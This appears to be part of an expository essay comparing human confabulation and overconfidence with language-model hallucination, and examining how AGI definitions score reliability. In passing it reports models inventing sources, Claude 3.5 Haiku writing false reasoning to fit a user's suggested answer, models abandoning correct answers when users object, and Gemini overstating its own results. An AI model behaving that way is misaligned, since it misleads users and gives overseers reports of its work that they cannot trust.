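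Loftus and Pickrell also suggest how the false memory forms. The mind first stores the story with a label that marks it as someone's suggestion. The label then fades, while the story mixes with real memories of malls and of other stories about lost children. On this account, people often have some idea at first of where a memory came from, but later lose track of it. A model that answers closed-book usually can't identify the page it learned a fact from, because pretraining doesn't attach sources to what the model learns.

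### Vivid memories of 11 September

Many people say they remember exactly where they were when they heard about a disaster or an assassination. Psychologists call such memories flashbulb memories. On 12 September 2001, Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, asked 54 students at Duke University how they had heard about the previous day's terrorist attacks. The students also described an ordinary event from the same few days, such as a party. A third of them answered the same questions again after one week, a third after six weeks and a third after 32 weeks.

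The researchers compared the two sets of answers detail by detail. If a student first wrote that Mike had been there and later wrote that it was Sue, at least one answer was wrong. Memories of the 11 September attacks were no more consistent than memories of the ordinary event, and both became less consistent over time. But the students' belief in their memories fell only for the ordinary event, and their memories of the attacks stayed vivid. *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy* (Talarico and Rubin, 2007) found the same pattern over a year.

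The students' confident errors are a closer match for a model's overconfidence. Talarico and Rubin found them much as Kalai and colleagues found DeepSeek-V3's, by asking again and comparing the answers. A student who feels sure that Sue was there has no more warning of the mistake than a reader who sees only one of DeepSeek's three birthdays. But the students were wrong only about details of a morning they had really lived through.

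### Opinions on a law that doesn't exist

People come closer to inventing facts when asked about something that doesn't exist. *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (Bishop et al., 1980) describes a Cincinnati-area survey that asked whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. No such law existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, about one in ten or fewer gave one.

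Most of the people who gave an opinion were presumably guessing what the law was about, because the question implied that it existed and that they should have a view. This supports the comparison with a student in an exam. Most of them could also tell that they knew nothing about the law, since inviting them to say so was enough to stop them from giving an opinion.

Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, use invented things to measure how much people exaggerate their knowledge. Respondents rate how familiar they are with a list of people, events and products, a fifth of which don't exist. The Paulhus Lab describes a version with 150 items, so 30 are invented. Suppose Ruth and Tom answer as follows:

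| | Real items claimed (of 120) | Invented items claimed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90 (75%) | 3 (10%) |
| Tom | 108 (90%) | 18 (60%) |

Tom claims to know more, but Ruth is much better at telling real things from invented ones. The method scores the two separately, as bias and accuracy.

Paulhus and Harms, in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, found that the accuracy score was strongly associated with scores on two standard IQ tests (standardised coefficients of 0.50 to 0.59, where 0 would mean no association). This gives some support to the idea that intelligent people are better at recognising what they don't know. But people also get a higher accuracy score if they have heard of more of the real items, so the result doesn't separate knowledge from awareness of its limits. It also describes a difference of degree among people who are all generally intelligent.

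Knowing a little about a subject can make people more likely to claim knowledge they don't have. In 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented terms such as "pre-rated stocks". Familiar names seem to have a similar effect on language models.

People are also overconfident about ordinary facts. In a typical experiment, they say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure they are. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed this research in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1982). When people said they were completely certain, they were right only about 80% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, the pattern that Michael and colleagues later found in language models.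 In other experiments, people were sure enough of their wrong answers to bet money on them.

### Reasons people make up

The clearest examples of healthy people inventing things concern their own behaviour. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe one in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When explaining their choices, they talked about the stockings' quality. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

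In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly switch the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

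These explanations count as confabulation, since people seem to believe them. They are also very similar to the false working that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote when a user suggested an answer to a maths problem. If general intelligence required always reporting one's own reasoning correctly, few people, if any, would qualify.

The resemblance is weaker for facts about the outside world. A shopper who makes up a reason for liking a pair of stockings would probably not make up the manufacturer's address. People seem much better at judging whether they know an address than at identifying what caused their choices, and most of the striking evidence of confabulation in healthy people concerns those causes.

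### Patients who confabulate

Some patients with brain damage make up whole events without encouragement. Some have Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking, and others have had a burst blood vessel near the front of the brain. Neurologists distinguish provoked confabulation, in which a patient gives a false answer to a question, from spontaneous confabulation, in which a patient produces false stories unprompted and may act on them. The neurologist Armin Schnider has described a woman in hospital who insisted on leaving to feed her baby, although her child was more than 30 years old.

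Provoked confabulation is closer to normal memory. Michael Kopelman reported in *Two Types of Confabulation* (1987) that patients' errors in retelling a short story resembled those healthy people made after a much longer delay. A weak memory seems to produce this kind of error whether brain damage or time weakened it.

Schnider explains spontaneous confabulation differently. He showed patients a series of pictures and asked them to say which ones had already appeared in that series. Later he showed the same pictures in a different order and told the patients to ignore the earlier series. Those who confabulated spontaneously increasingly mistook pictures from the earlier series for repeats in the current one. Schnider concluded that their brains fail to filter out memories that are irrelevant to the present, such as the hospitalised woman's memory of feeding a baby decades earlier.

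A difference in how errors arise weakens the comparison between confabulating patients and language models. When Schnider and colleagues asked patients about things that don't exist, those who confabulated spontaneously were not especially likely to make up an answer. Their stories consisted largely of real memories put in the wrong place or time. A model that invents a journal article, by contrast, does so because it lacks the information to answer correctly.

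Doctors don't usually conclude from confabulation that these patients lack general intelligence. Korsakoff's syndrome is usually described as a memory impairment out of proportion to any other cognitive loss, in a patient who is alert and responsive. Many patients score close to normal on IQ tests but far lower on memory tests. They can hold a conversation, do arithmetic and understand a joke.

So confabulation doesn't disqualify people from general intelligence, even when it is frequent and sincere. This doesn't mean that models are generally intelligent. Doctors have independent evidence of what a patient can do, including the life the patient led before the illness, but a model's defenders have to supply such evidence separately. Confabulation can still make someone unfit for most jobs. A patient who tries to leave hospital to feed an imaginary baby can't live alone, and an employer wouldn't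 trust them to keep records.

### How well people know what they don't know

The evidence so far makes people look less reliable than they are, because psychologists design these experiments to produce errors. Other experiments show that people have a useful sense of what they know.

In 1965 Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, he asked whether they felt they would recognise it, then gave them several options. People picked the right answer much more often when they had felt that they knew it. This "feeling of knowing" is imperfect, but it gives people information about a memory they can't yet retrieve. It helps them judge whether to keep searching their memory, as they might for an actor's name but not for the actor's telephone number.

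People can also recognise their own ignorance quickly. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey showed in *Decisions About Ignorance* (1981) that people say "I don't know" fastest when they have nothing relevant in memory. For example, someone who has never heard of a composer can say they don't know when the composer was born without considering any dates. People take longer if an experimenter has told them that a fact is unknown, because they first have to retrieve that statement.

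Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith tested whether people use this sense when the penalty for mistakes rises. In their 1996 experiments, participants could withhold answers. The penalty for a wrong answer equalled the reward for a right one in one condition and was ten times the reward in another. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, these penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 91% (10/11). With the larger penalty, people gave fewer answers and a larger share of them were right, which is the behavioural calibration that Kalai and colleagues want from models.

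Confidence can even be a good guide in eyewitness identification, which has a terrible reputation. John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, reviewed experiments in which witnesses tried to pick out a culprit. They found that high confidence implies high accuracy if the police follow a few rules:

- The line-up contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the others.
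- The officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is.
- The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The witness states a level of confidence immediately, at the first identification.

In experiments that met these conditions, witnesses who identified the suspect with high confidence were typically right about 95% of the time or more. (This doesn't count witnesses who chose one of the other people, whom the police know to be innocent.)

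Other people can change a witness's confidence. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed this in 1998 with witnesses who had all picked an innocent person. Those who heard the experimenter say "Good, you identified the suspect" later remembered having been much more certain than those who heard nothing. A hesitant witness may therefore sound completely sure by the time of a trial. Training on human feedback apparently had a similar effect on the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, with approval raising their confidence but not their accuracy.

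People's advantage, then, is that they usually notice when they know nothing at all. They are much worse at noticing when a vivid memory is wrong. Models of the o3 generation often failed at both, but newer ones abstain far more often.

### The same tasks for people and models

Comparing separate studies of people and models has an obvious weakness, since the questions differ. A few researchers have given both the same task.

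*Large Language Models Are Overconfident and Amplify Human Bias* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the confidence of five models with that of people on reasoning problems. All five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. The people were about as accurate as the better models but much less overconfident. Similarly, in *ConfidenceBench*, a single human volunteer was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at judging which answers to trust.

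In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to estimate their performance both before and after a task. The tasks were predicting the results of American football games and the Oscars, answering trivia questions and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand, by similar amounts. People usually adjusted their estimates after seeing how the task went, but the models often didn't. Gemini was the most extreme case. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14.

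Gemini's estimate is a much stranger error than ordinary overconfidence, because a person who had failed at almost every sketch would know it had gone badly. But these models date from 2023 and 2024, and better training may have corrected much of this since.

Doctors also make mistakes when they summarize hospital stays. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors' summaries of 100 hospital stays with summaries of the same stays by a model of the GPT-4 generation. Doctors who didn't know which was which rated the two about equally for overall quality, but found an average of 2.9 errors per summary in the model's and 1.8 in the doctors'. These figures include omissions, so they don't measure hallucination alone.

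In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for a subtler fault, overgeneralisation. For example, if a trial finds that a drug helped the patients who took part, a summary that says "the drug helps patients" turns a result about one group into a claim about patients in general. The odds of overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same kind of medical research.

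Experts also misreport the research they cite. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas (2025) combined studies that had checked citations in medical journals against their sources. About 17% of the citations misrepresented the source, and roughly half of those errors were serious. The equivalent figures from *HalluHard*'s research questions were 24% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search and 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, counting only claims with a correct reference. Medical authors did better than both models, but their lead over Claude is small given that they had months to write and other researchers reviewed their work. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since *HalluHard* uses deliberately hard questions and a strict judge.

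People who know their subject make errors even in careful work, and the dispute over the shopping-centre experiment contains an example. Szojka and colleagues write that 14% "of the participants judged by researchers as having false memories" said they remembered the event. In the original paper, the 14% is a share of all participants. The share among those judged to have false memories could be as high as 40%, because 17 people said they remembered the event and the researchers judged 43 to have a false memory of it. Szojka and colleagues describe the figure correctly elsewhere on the same page, so this is only a slip in wording.

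People rarely invent an entire source, though they do sometimes cite one that doesn't exist. Anne-Wil Harzing found in 2017 that nearly 400 papers cited "The art of writing a scientific article", which the publisher Elsevier had made up as an example of how to format a reference. Authors had apparently left the example in or copied it by mistake. A chatbot can invent a new article, with a plausible title and authors, whenever someone asks.

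### Do models hallucinate less than people?

Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that the comparison depends on how one measures hallucination, but he suspected that models probably hallucinate less than people, and in more surprising ways. Researchers can test both whether models hallucinate less and whether their hallucinations are more surprising.

The comparisons above don't support the first half of Amodei's claim for the models of that time. The models were more overconfident than people of similar accuracy, made more errors in medical summaries, and misrepresented sources more often. The claim is more plausible for broad factual questions. If someone had to answer all 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience without looking anything up, almost all the answers would be wrong, and any leading model would make fewer false statements. But a normal person allowed to say "I don't know" would say it to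 most of the questions, and would then make fewer false statements than the models. The claim therefore depends on whether people may abstain, which in ordinary life they usually can.

The newest models may have changed this. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only about two in 100 questions on the new version of that test. People haven't taken the test under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether they would invent answers more often, but the result for the imaginary law suggests that some might.

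The second half of the remark is much easier to defend. When people are wrong, the cause is usually easy to identify: an associated word, a relative's story, or a real memory from the wrong year. It's much harder to predict that a model that can solve olympiad problems will invent a pet chicken called Henrietta. This makes models' errors harder to catch, because users can't rely on their experience of where people go wrong.

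### Corrections and copies

People and models also respond differently when told they are wrong. Loftus and Pickrell persuaded a participant called Becca that she had once got lost in a mall. She found the truth so hard to believe that she telephoned both her parents, which was a sensible way to check. People often go on using false information even after accepting that it's false. A model tends to apologise at once, but it may also abandon a correct answer if a user objects. Unless the developer has given it some form of memory, it will also repeat the original mistake in the next conversation, whereas Becca would presumably remember what she learned.

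Human and model errors also differ in how many people a single error reaches. If three doctors each misread 10% of scans and make their mistakes independently, all three will misread the same scan only once in 1,000 times (0.1³). If three hospitals use copies of a model with the same error rate, and the copies always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong about 10% of scans, and getting a second or third opinion from another copy won't catch any of the errors.

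Real models fall between these extremes. Copies of a model often disagree about an obscure birthday but tend to agree on a popular misconception. Different models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. People share misconceptions too, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but they have learned from different books, teachers and experiences. A popular model can also repeat an eccentric mistake to millions of users, while a person's usually reaches few other people.

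| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Low when they can say "I don't know"; much higher under pressure or suggestion | Varies widely between models; higher than people's in most direct comparisons so far, which used older models |
| Invented detail | Common in explanations of their own choices and after suggestion; whole invented facts or sources are rare | Can include whole people, articles and events, without any suggestion |
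| Awareness of source | Often present at first, then fades or attaches to the wrong event | Usually absent closed-book; available with search, though the model may misreport the source |
| Response to correction | Often resist, but can check and remember the result | Usually give in at once, sometimes when they were right; forget the correction unless something stores it |
| Same error in many copies | Shared misconceptions, but individual memory errors differ | Systematic errors recur in every copy and often in other models; arbitrary inventions vary |

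## How reliable must a system be to count as generally intelligent?

A definition of AGI has to allow some errors, because everyone sometimes states a falsehood with confidence. Definitions differ so much in how many errors they allow that a model can meet one and fail another with the same answers.

### Four points out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult, and they score systems against this definition out of 100. They give 10 points to each of ten abilities. One ability, retrieving knowledge from long-term memory, is split into 6 points for fluency (one task is to list as many uses for a pencil as possible) and 4 for avoiding hallucination. GPT-4 scores 27 in total and GPT-5 scores 57, but both get 0 for avoiding hallucination.

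Under this definition, hallucination is worth 4 of 100 points. That is as much as transcribing speech and less than half as much as speed, which includes reacting to a blue flash and drawing circles with a mouse. Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so a system that failed only on hallucination would score 96 and be disqualified.

If general intelligence requires a score of 100, hallucination disqualifies a system, but so does any other fault. A system that couldn't tell which of two notes is higher would also fall short, as would many people with university degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything they test, which is more than a degree requires. Failing this standard because of hallucination therefore doesn't show that hallucination is especially important.

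### The test behind the zero

Some of the sample questions for this part of the score contain false premises. One asks about the 1961 inaugural address in which Winston Churchill said "Ask not what your country can do for you", but the speaker was John F. Kennedy. Another asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never happened. To pass, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, without using search.

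A single pass mark hides progress among systems that fail it. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 26%. If a model had to get fewer than 6% wrong to pass, both would score 0, and so would a model that got 6% wrong.

Predicting whether the newest models would pass requires using their results on another closed-book test, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. It also requires choosing a denominator for the error rate, because the sentence that sets the pass mark doesn't specify one. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 2% of all questions incorrectly, Gemini 4 Carbon just under 5% and Claude Fable 5.1 22%. As a share of only the questions each model didn't answer correctly, wrong answers made up 4%, 11% and about 69%, respectively.

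If the models behaved the same way on SimpleQA, Argon would pass by either measure, Carbon by only one, and Fable by neither. But the questions are different, and AA-Omniscience includes an instruction that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A model might guess more without it. SimpleQA also has an estimated error rate of around 3%, so faults in the test could use up more than half of the errors a model is allowed, even if it answered every question correctly. Argon would probably still pass, but passing might not earn all 4 points, since Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

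A well-educated adult could pass a reliability test by answering "I don't know" to nearly every question. So could a program that prints only "I don't know", although it would get no points for general knowledge. The adult's success would also depend on how the examiner asked the questions, because people are much more willing to answer when they aren't offered "I don't know" as an option.

The 5% limit on hallucination has no stated connection to human performance. By contrast, a system has to be as fluent as a typical well-educated adult, and it has to transcribe clean speech with an error rate below a human rate of 5.83%. Setting a comparable limit for hallucination would require testing people on SimpleQA.

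### Two ways of averaging

Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 without being able to store any new long-term memories, which they describe as a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the arithmetic instead. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency, or 67%, and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucination. Fluency makes up 60% of the retrieval score, so the weighted arithmetic mean is

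0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 0 = 40.2.

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores, with the weights as exponents:

67^0.6 × 0^0.4 = 0.

Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of the full score so that the result doesn't vanish completely, which gives 0.3.

The arithmetic mean lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. With the geometric mean, a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero, just as a box with no height has no volume. By this measure, a generally intelligent system needs at least some of every ability.

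With GPT-5's fluency and different scores for avoiding hallucination, the two means would be:

| Avoiding hallucination | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 31.3 |
| 50 | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| 100 | 80.2 | 78.6 |

The two means differ enormously when the hallucination score is zero, but hardly at all when it is 50 or higher. The geometric mean in effect disqualifies a system that cannot avoid hallucination at all, and only lowers the overall score of one that can partly avoid it.

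It therefore matters a great deal that GPT-5's zero means only that it missed the pass mark, not that it hallucinated on every question. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini either answered correctly or abstained on 74% of the questions. If it got 74 for that, and had GPT-5's fluency, both means would be about 70. The replacement for zero is also arbitrary. If it were 1% of the full score instead of a millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean for retrieval would be about 12.

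Fourati also calculates an overall score by averaging over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to some stricter than the geometric mean. GPT-4 gets 7 and GPT-5 gets 24. Hallucination plays only a small part in these low scores. The calculation starts from the ten ability scores, and GPT-5's zero for hallucination has already been averaged arithmetically into its retrieval score of 40. Its remaining zero is for storing new memories. Eliminating hallucination completely would raise GPT-5's overall geometric mean only from 16 to about 17.

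If hallucination were scored as an eleventh ability instead of as part of retrieval, GPT-5's overall geometric mean would fall to about 5, even though its answers would be the same. We can't use a score that depends so much on how researchers group abilities to decide whether hallucination rules out general intelligence.

Fourati defends the stricter approach with evidence from psychology and engineering. People who do well in one mental ability tend to do well in others, and the weakest part of a complex system can limit the whole. But the correlation between abilities doesn't show that general intelligence requires every one of them. A geometric mean could score patients with Korsakoff's syndrome near zero because of their poor memory. That seems wrong, since many of them have close to normal IQ scores.

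### Unequal weights

Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that the ten abilities should not all count equally. A slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Weighting the abilities equally implies that these two faults are equally serious, which is itself a strong claim about intelligence.

Reynolds would weight each ability mainly by how strongly it correlates with general intelligence in people, and partly by whether it seems to support the other abilities. In an illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, storing and retrieving memories 7% each, and speed 6%.

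Under these weights, hallucination would be worth 2.8 points instead of 4, if it remained 40% of retrieval. GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 64, because the model is strong in most of the abilities that gain weight. Storing memories would count for only one point more than speed, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that a system that can't store memories lacks something essential. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and would later add a term for how much each ability stabilises the rest. Retrieval might then gain weight, since better retrieval reduces hallucinations.

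The other objection in *From Checklists to Clusters* is more directly about reliability. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first test records an ability that the model can't be said to have. Reynolds compares intelligence to a biological species, whose typical features occur together because of mechanisms such as reproduction. Intelligence would then consist of abilities plus whatever keeps them working under stress. One proposed measure is whether a system makes fewer mistakes when it gets several attempts and a chance to reflect. On this account, a model that invents a birthday and then catches the error is more intelligent than one that repeats it, even if their first answers are equally bad.

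### Better than half of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which builds on this scheme, gives the 99th percentile as the next level. Levels above Emerging compare the system with people who have the relevant skill, so to count as Competent at writing English, a system has to match fluent, literate adults.

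In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading models Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most tasks, including those that involve factuality. The models therefore counted as Emerging AGI overall. A model has to reach a level on only most tasks to qualify for it, so one that remained poor at factuality could still become a Competent AGI by improving at other tasks.

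Percentiles are harder to apply to hallucination than to essays, because someone must first decide what being good at factuality means. A median lawyer might answer 30 of 100 difficult legal questions correctly and five wrongly, and decline the other 65. A model might answer 57 correctly and 37 wrongly, as GPT-5.5 did on the original AA-Omniscience. The model beats the lawyer on correct answers. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, the lawyer wins by 25 to 20. If only false statements count, the lawyer is far ahead.

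Morris and colleagues are stricter about metacognition, which they call a key prerequisite for generality. Their example is knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help. By that standard, errors would count as a shortfall, but being completely unable to recognise when it needs help would nearly disqualify a system.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also treats metacognition as a separate category, which includes knowing one's limitations and "metamemory", which covers knowledge of what one's memory contains. The 100-point score has no such entry among its ten abilities. The closest is the 4 points for avoiding hallucination, but these are a poor substitute because a model can earn them by declining every obscure question, whether or not it has learned the answer.

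### Doing the same thing twice

A success rate also doesn't show whether a system will succeed at the same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

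- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way each time;
- robustness to rewording, changed data formats and broken tools;
- predictability, or whether its confidence shows when it will fail;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

One of the consistency measures shows why accuracy isn't enough. If an agent completes a task in a proportion p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always completes the same six tasks out of ten and fails the other four, so p is either 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1 on every task. The second completes each task in 60% of its attempts, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second could fail at any task.

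The Princeton team tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail, and asked the agents to rate their confidence afterwards. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on 26 customer-service tasks and hardly at all on 165 general research tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools but often did worse with reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

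The findings on confidence are the most relevant to hallucination. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to successes than to failures, did not improve consistently. On the research tasks, discrimination got worse in some of the newest models.

These results come from two benchmarks, and Rabanser and colleagues tested only one agent design on each. The benchmarks measure success at tasks, so a failure needn't involve a false statement. The study also compares models with one another, not with people, who might well handle the same refund request differently on different days. It shows that accuracy and reliability can diverge in agents, but not that agents are less reliable than a person has to be.

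One objection is that reliability will come on its own as agents improve, because an agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent and its complete confidence would always be justified. Rabanser and colleagues accept this point about perfect agents but reply that it applies only at or very near perfection. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones.

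### One adult, one professional, one institution

The debate uses at least three human standards, and people often switch between them without saying so.

Chen and colleagues use the individual human as the standard for general intelligence. Their argument that AGI doesn't require perfection depends on this choice, since any one person has gaps in knowledge and makes confident mistakes. The average adult sets a low standard for factual knowledge, which any leading model far exceeds in law, medicine and chemistry. The standard for admitting ignorance is higher, because most adults would say they have no idea if asked about the heating value of coal coke.

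Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with skilled adults, which for most work means professionals. OpenAI's charter does too, since it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A professional makes fewer errors than an average adult, but only within their own field. A cardiologist, for example, knows little more about shipping law than anyone else.

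Institutions do better than either. Suppose 10% of the claims in a reporter's first drafts are wrong. An editor catches 70% of the errors, and a fact-checker catches 70% of those that remain. If the two work independently, readers see errors in

10% × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9%

of the claims. A model with an error rate of 4% would be more accurate than the reporter but more than four times worse than the newspaper. Someone who complains that a chatbot is less accurate than an encyclopedia is making this kind of comparison.

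Aviation is an extreme case, with a US regulatory target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career would need 50,000 careers to reach a billion. The target makes sense only for a whole system of aircraft designers, inspectors, maintenance crews and pilots, and nobody would use it to measure a pilot's intelligence.

Marcus's position is harder to classify. Morris and colleagues quote his definition of AGI as intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which sounds like the standard of one person. One of his five proposed tests is to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, which many adults can do. But another is to write a 10,000-line program without any bugs, which software companies seldom manage even with reviewers and testers. A system could therefore be as reliable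 as a good programmer and still fail the programming test.

It isn't fair to deny that a model is intelligent because it is less reliable than an institution, since every person is less reliable than an institution too. A model working alone should be compared with a person working alone. If developers add search, a second model that checks the first one's claims and a human editor, they can compare the whole system with a newspaper. The checkers would need to make different mistakes from the model they check, though, or they would miss many of its errors.

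It is also unfair to hold a model to a professional standard if that means expert accuracy in every field at once. AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics, and nobody is an expert in all of them. But professionals recognise where their expertise ends. A cardiologist can refer a question about shipping law to a lawyer without knowing any shipping law. Ordinary people do the same every day, so it is fair to expect it of a model. A model can meet this requirement with far less than an expert's knowledge in most fields, and having more knowledge than any person does not guarantee that it will.

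An institution's standard can still be right for deciding how to use a model. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. A programmer who reviews an assistant's suggestions can tolerate one bad suggestion in ten, but when an agent issues refunds unsupervised, its errors directly cause losses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of such agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an agent that fails less often can still be more dangerous if its failures are worse. These are reasons to restrict what even a very intelligent system does.

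### The brilliant bluffer

Nadia is an exceptional engineer. She has designed bridges that work, speaks four languages and learns new subjects quickly. She also bluffs. When a colleague asks for an alloy's strength and she doesn't know it, she gives a plausible number in the same tone she uses for numbers she knows.

Nadia's colleagues would call her unreliable, check her figures and keep her away from the safety reports, but they wouldn't say that she lacks general intelligence. This suggests that reliability concerns fitness for use, since a firm can refuse to trust her with a job without changing its mind about how clever she is.

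That judgement assumes that Nadia knows when she is bluffing. Suppose the firm starts docking her pay for every wrong figure. If she stops making up numbers but still gives the ones she knows, then she could tell them apart all along, and her bluffing was a bad habit that her job had rewarded.

But suppose the penalty makes no difference because she believes what she makes up. She uses it in her own designs and can't understand why the bridges fail. On a long project, small early fabrications spoil everything that depends on them. Her unreliability would prevent her from achieving her own goals, as well as inconveniencing other people. Her colleagues might still call her intelligent because she knows many languages and learns quickly, but they would think that something was wrong with her mind as well as her manners.

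The example also relies on evidence independent of Nadia's answers, since the bridges are standing. If people knew her only from conversation, each bluff they discovered would make them wonder how many of her impressive answers were also bluffs. Bluffing would weaken the evidence of her intelligence even if it left her intelligence intact. People are partly in this position with a chatbot, although a program that runs or a proof that other mathematicians have checked also provides independent evidence.

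Reliability isn't wholly separate from intelligence. Morris and colleagues say that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but isn't reliably correct, doesn't yet perform well enough for its generality to count. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as independent of capability. Both can be right, because they mean different things by reliability. A system that can't get through a long task without inventing something lacks the ability to do the task, while one that can do it but guesses when nobody penalises guessing is using its ability badly.

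Intelligence includes the ability to tell a guess from something one knows and to act on the difference, because a mind without that ability can't plan around its own ignorance. The acceptable error rate is not part of intelligence, since it changes with the job even when the person doing it stays the same. A firm could sensibly ask an engineer for ten ideas for a new bridge in the morning and refuse to let her sign off the calculations in the afternoon.
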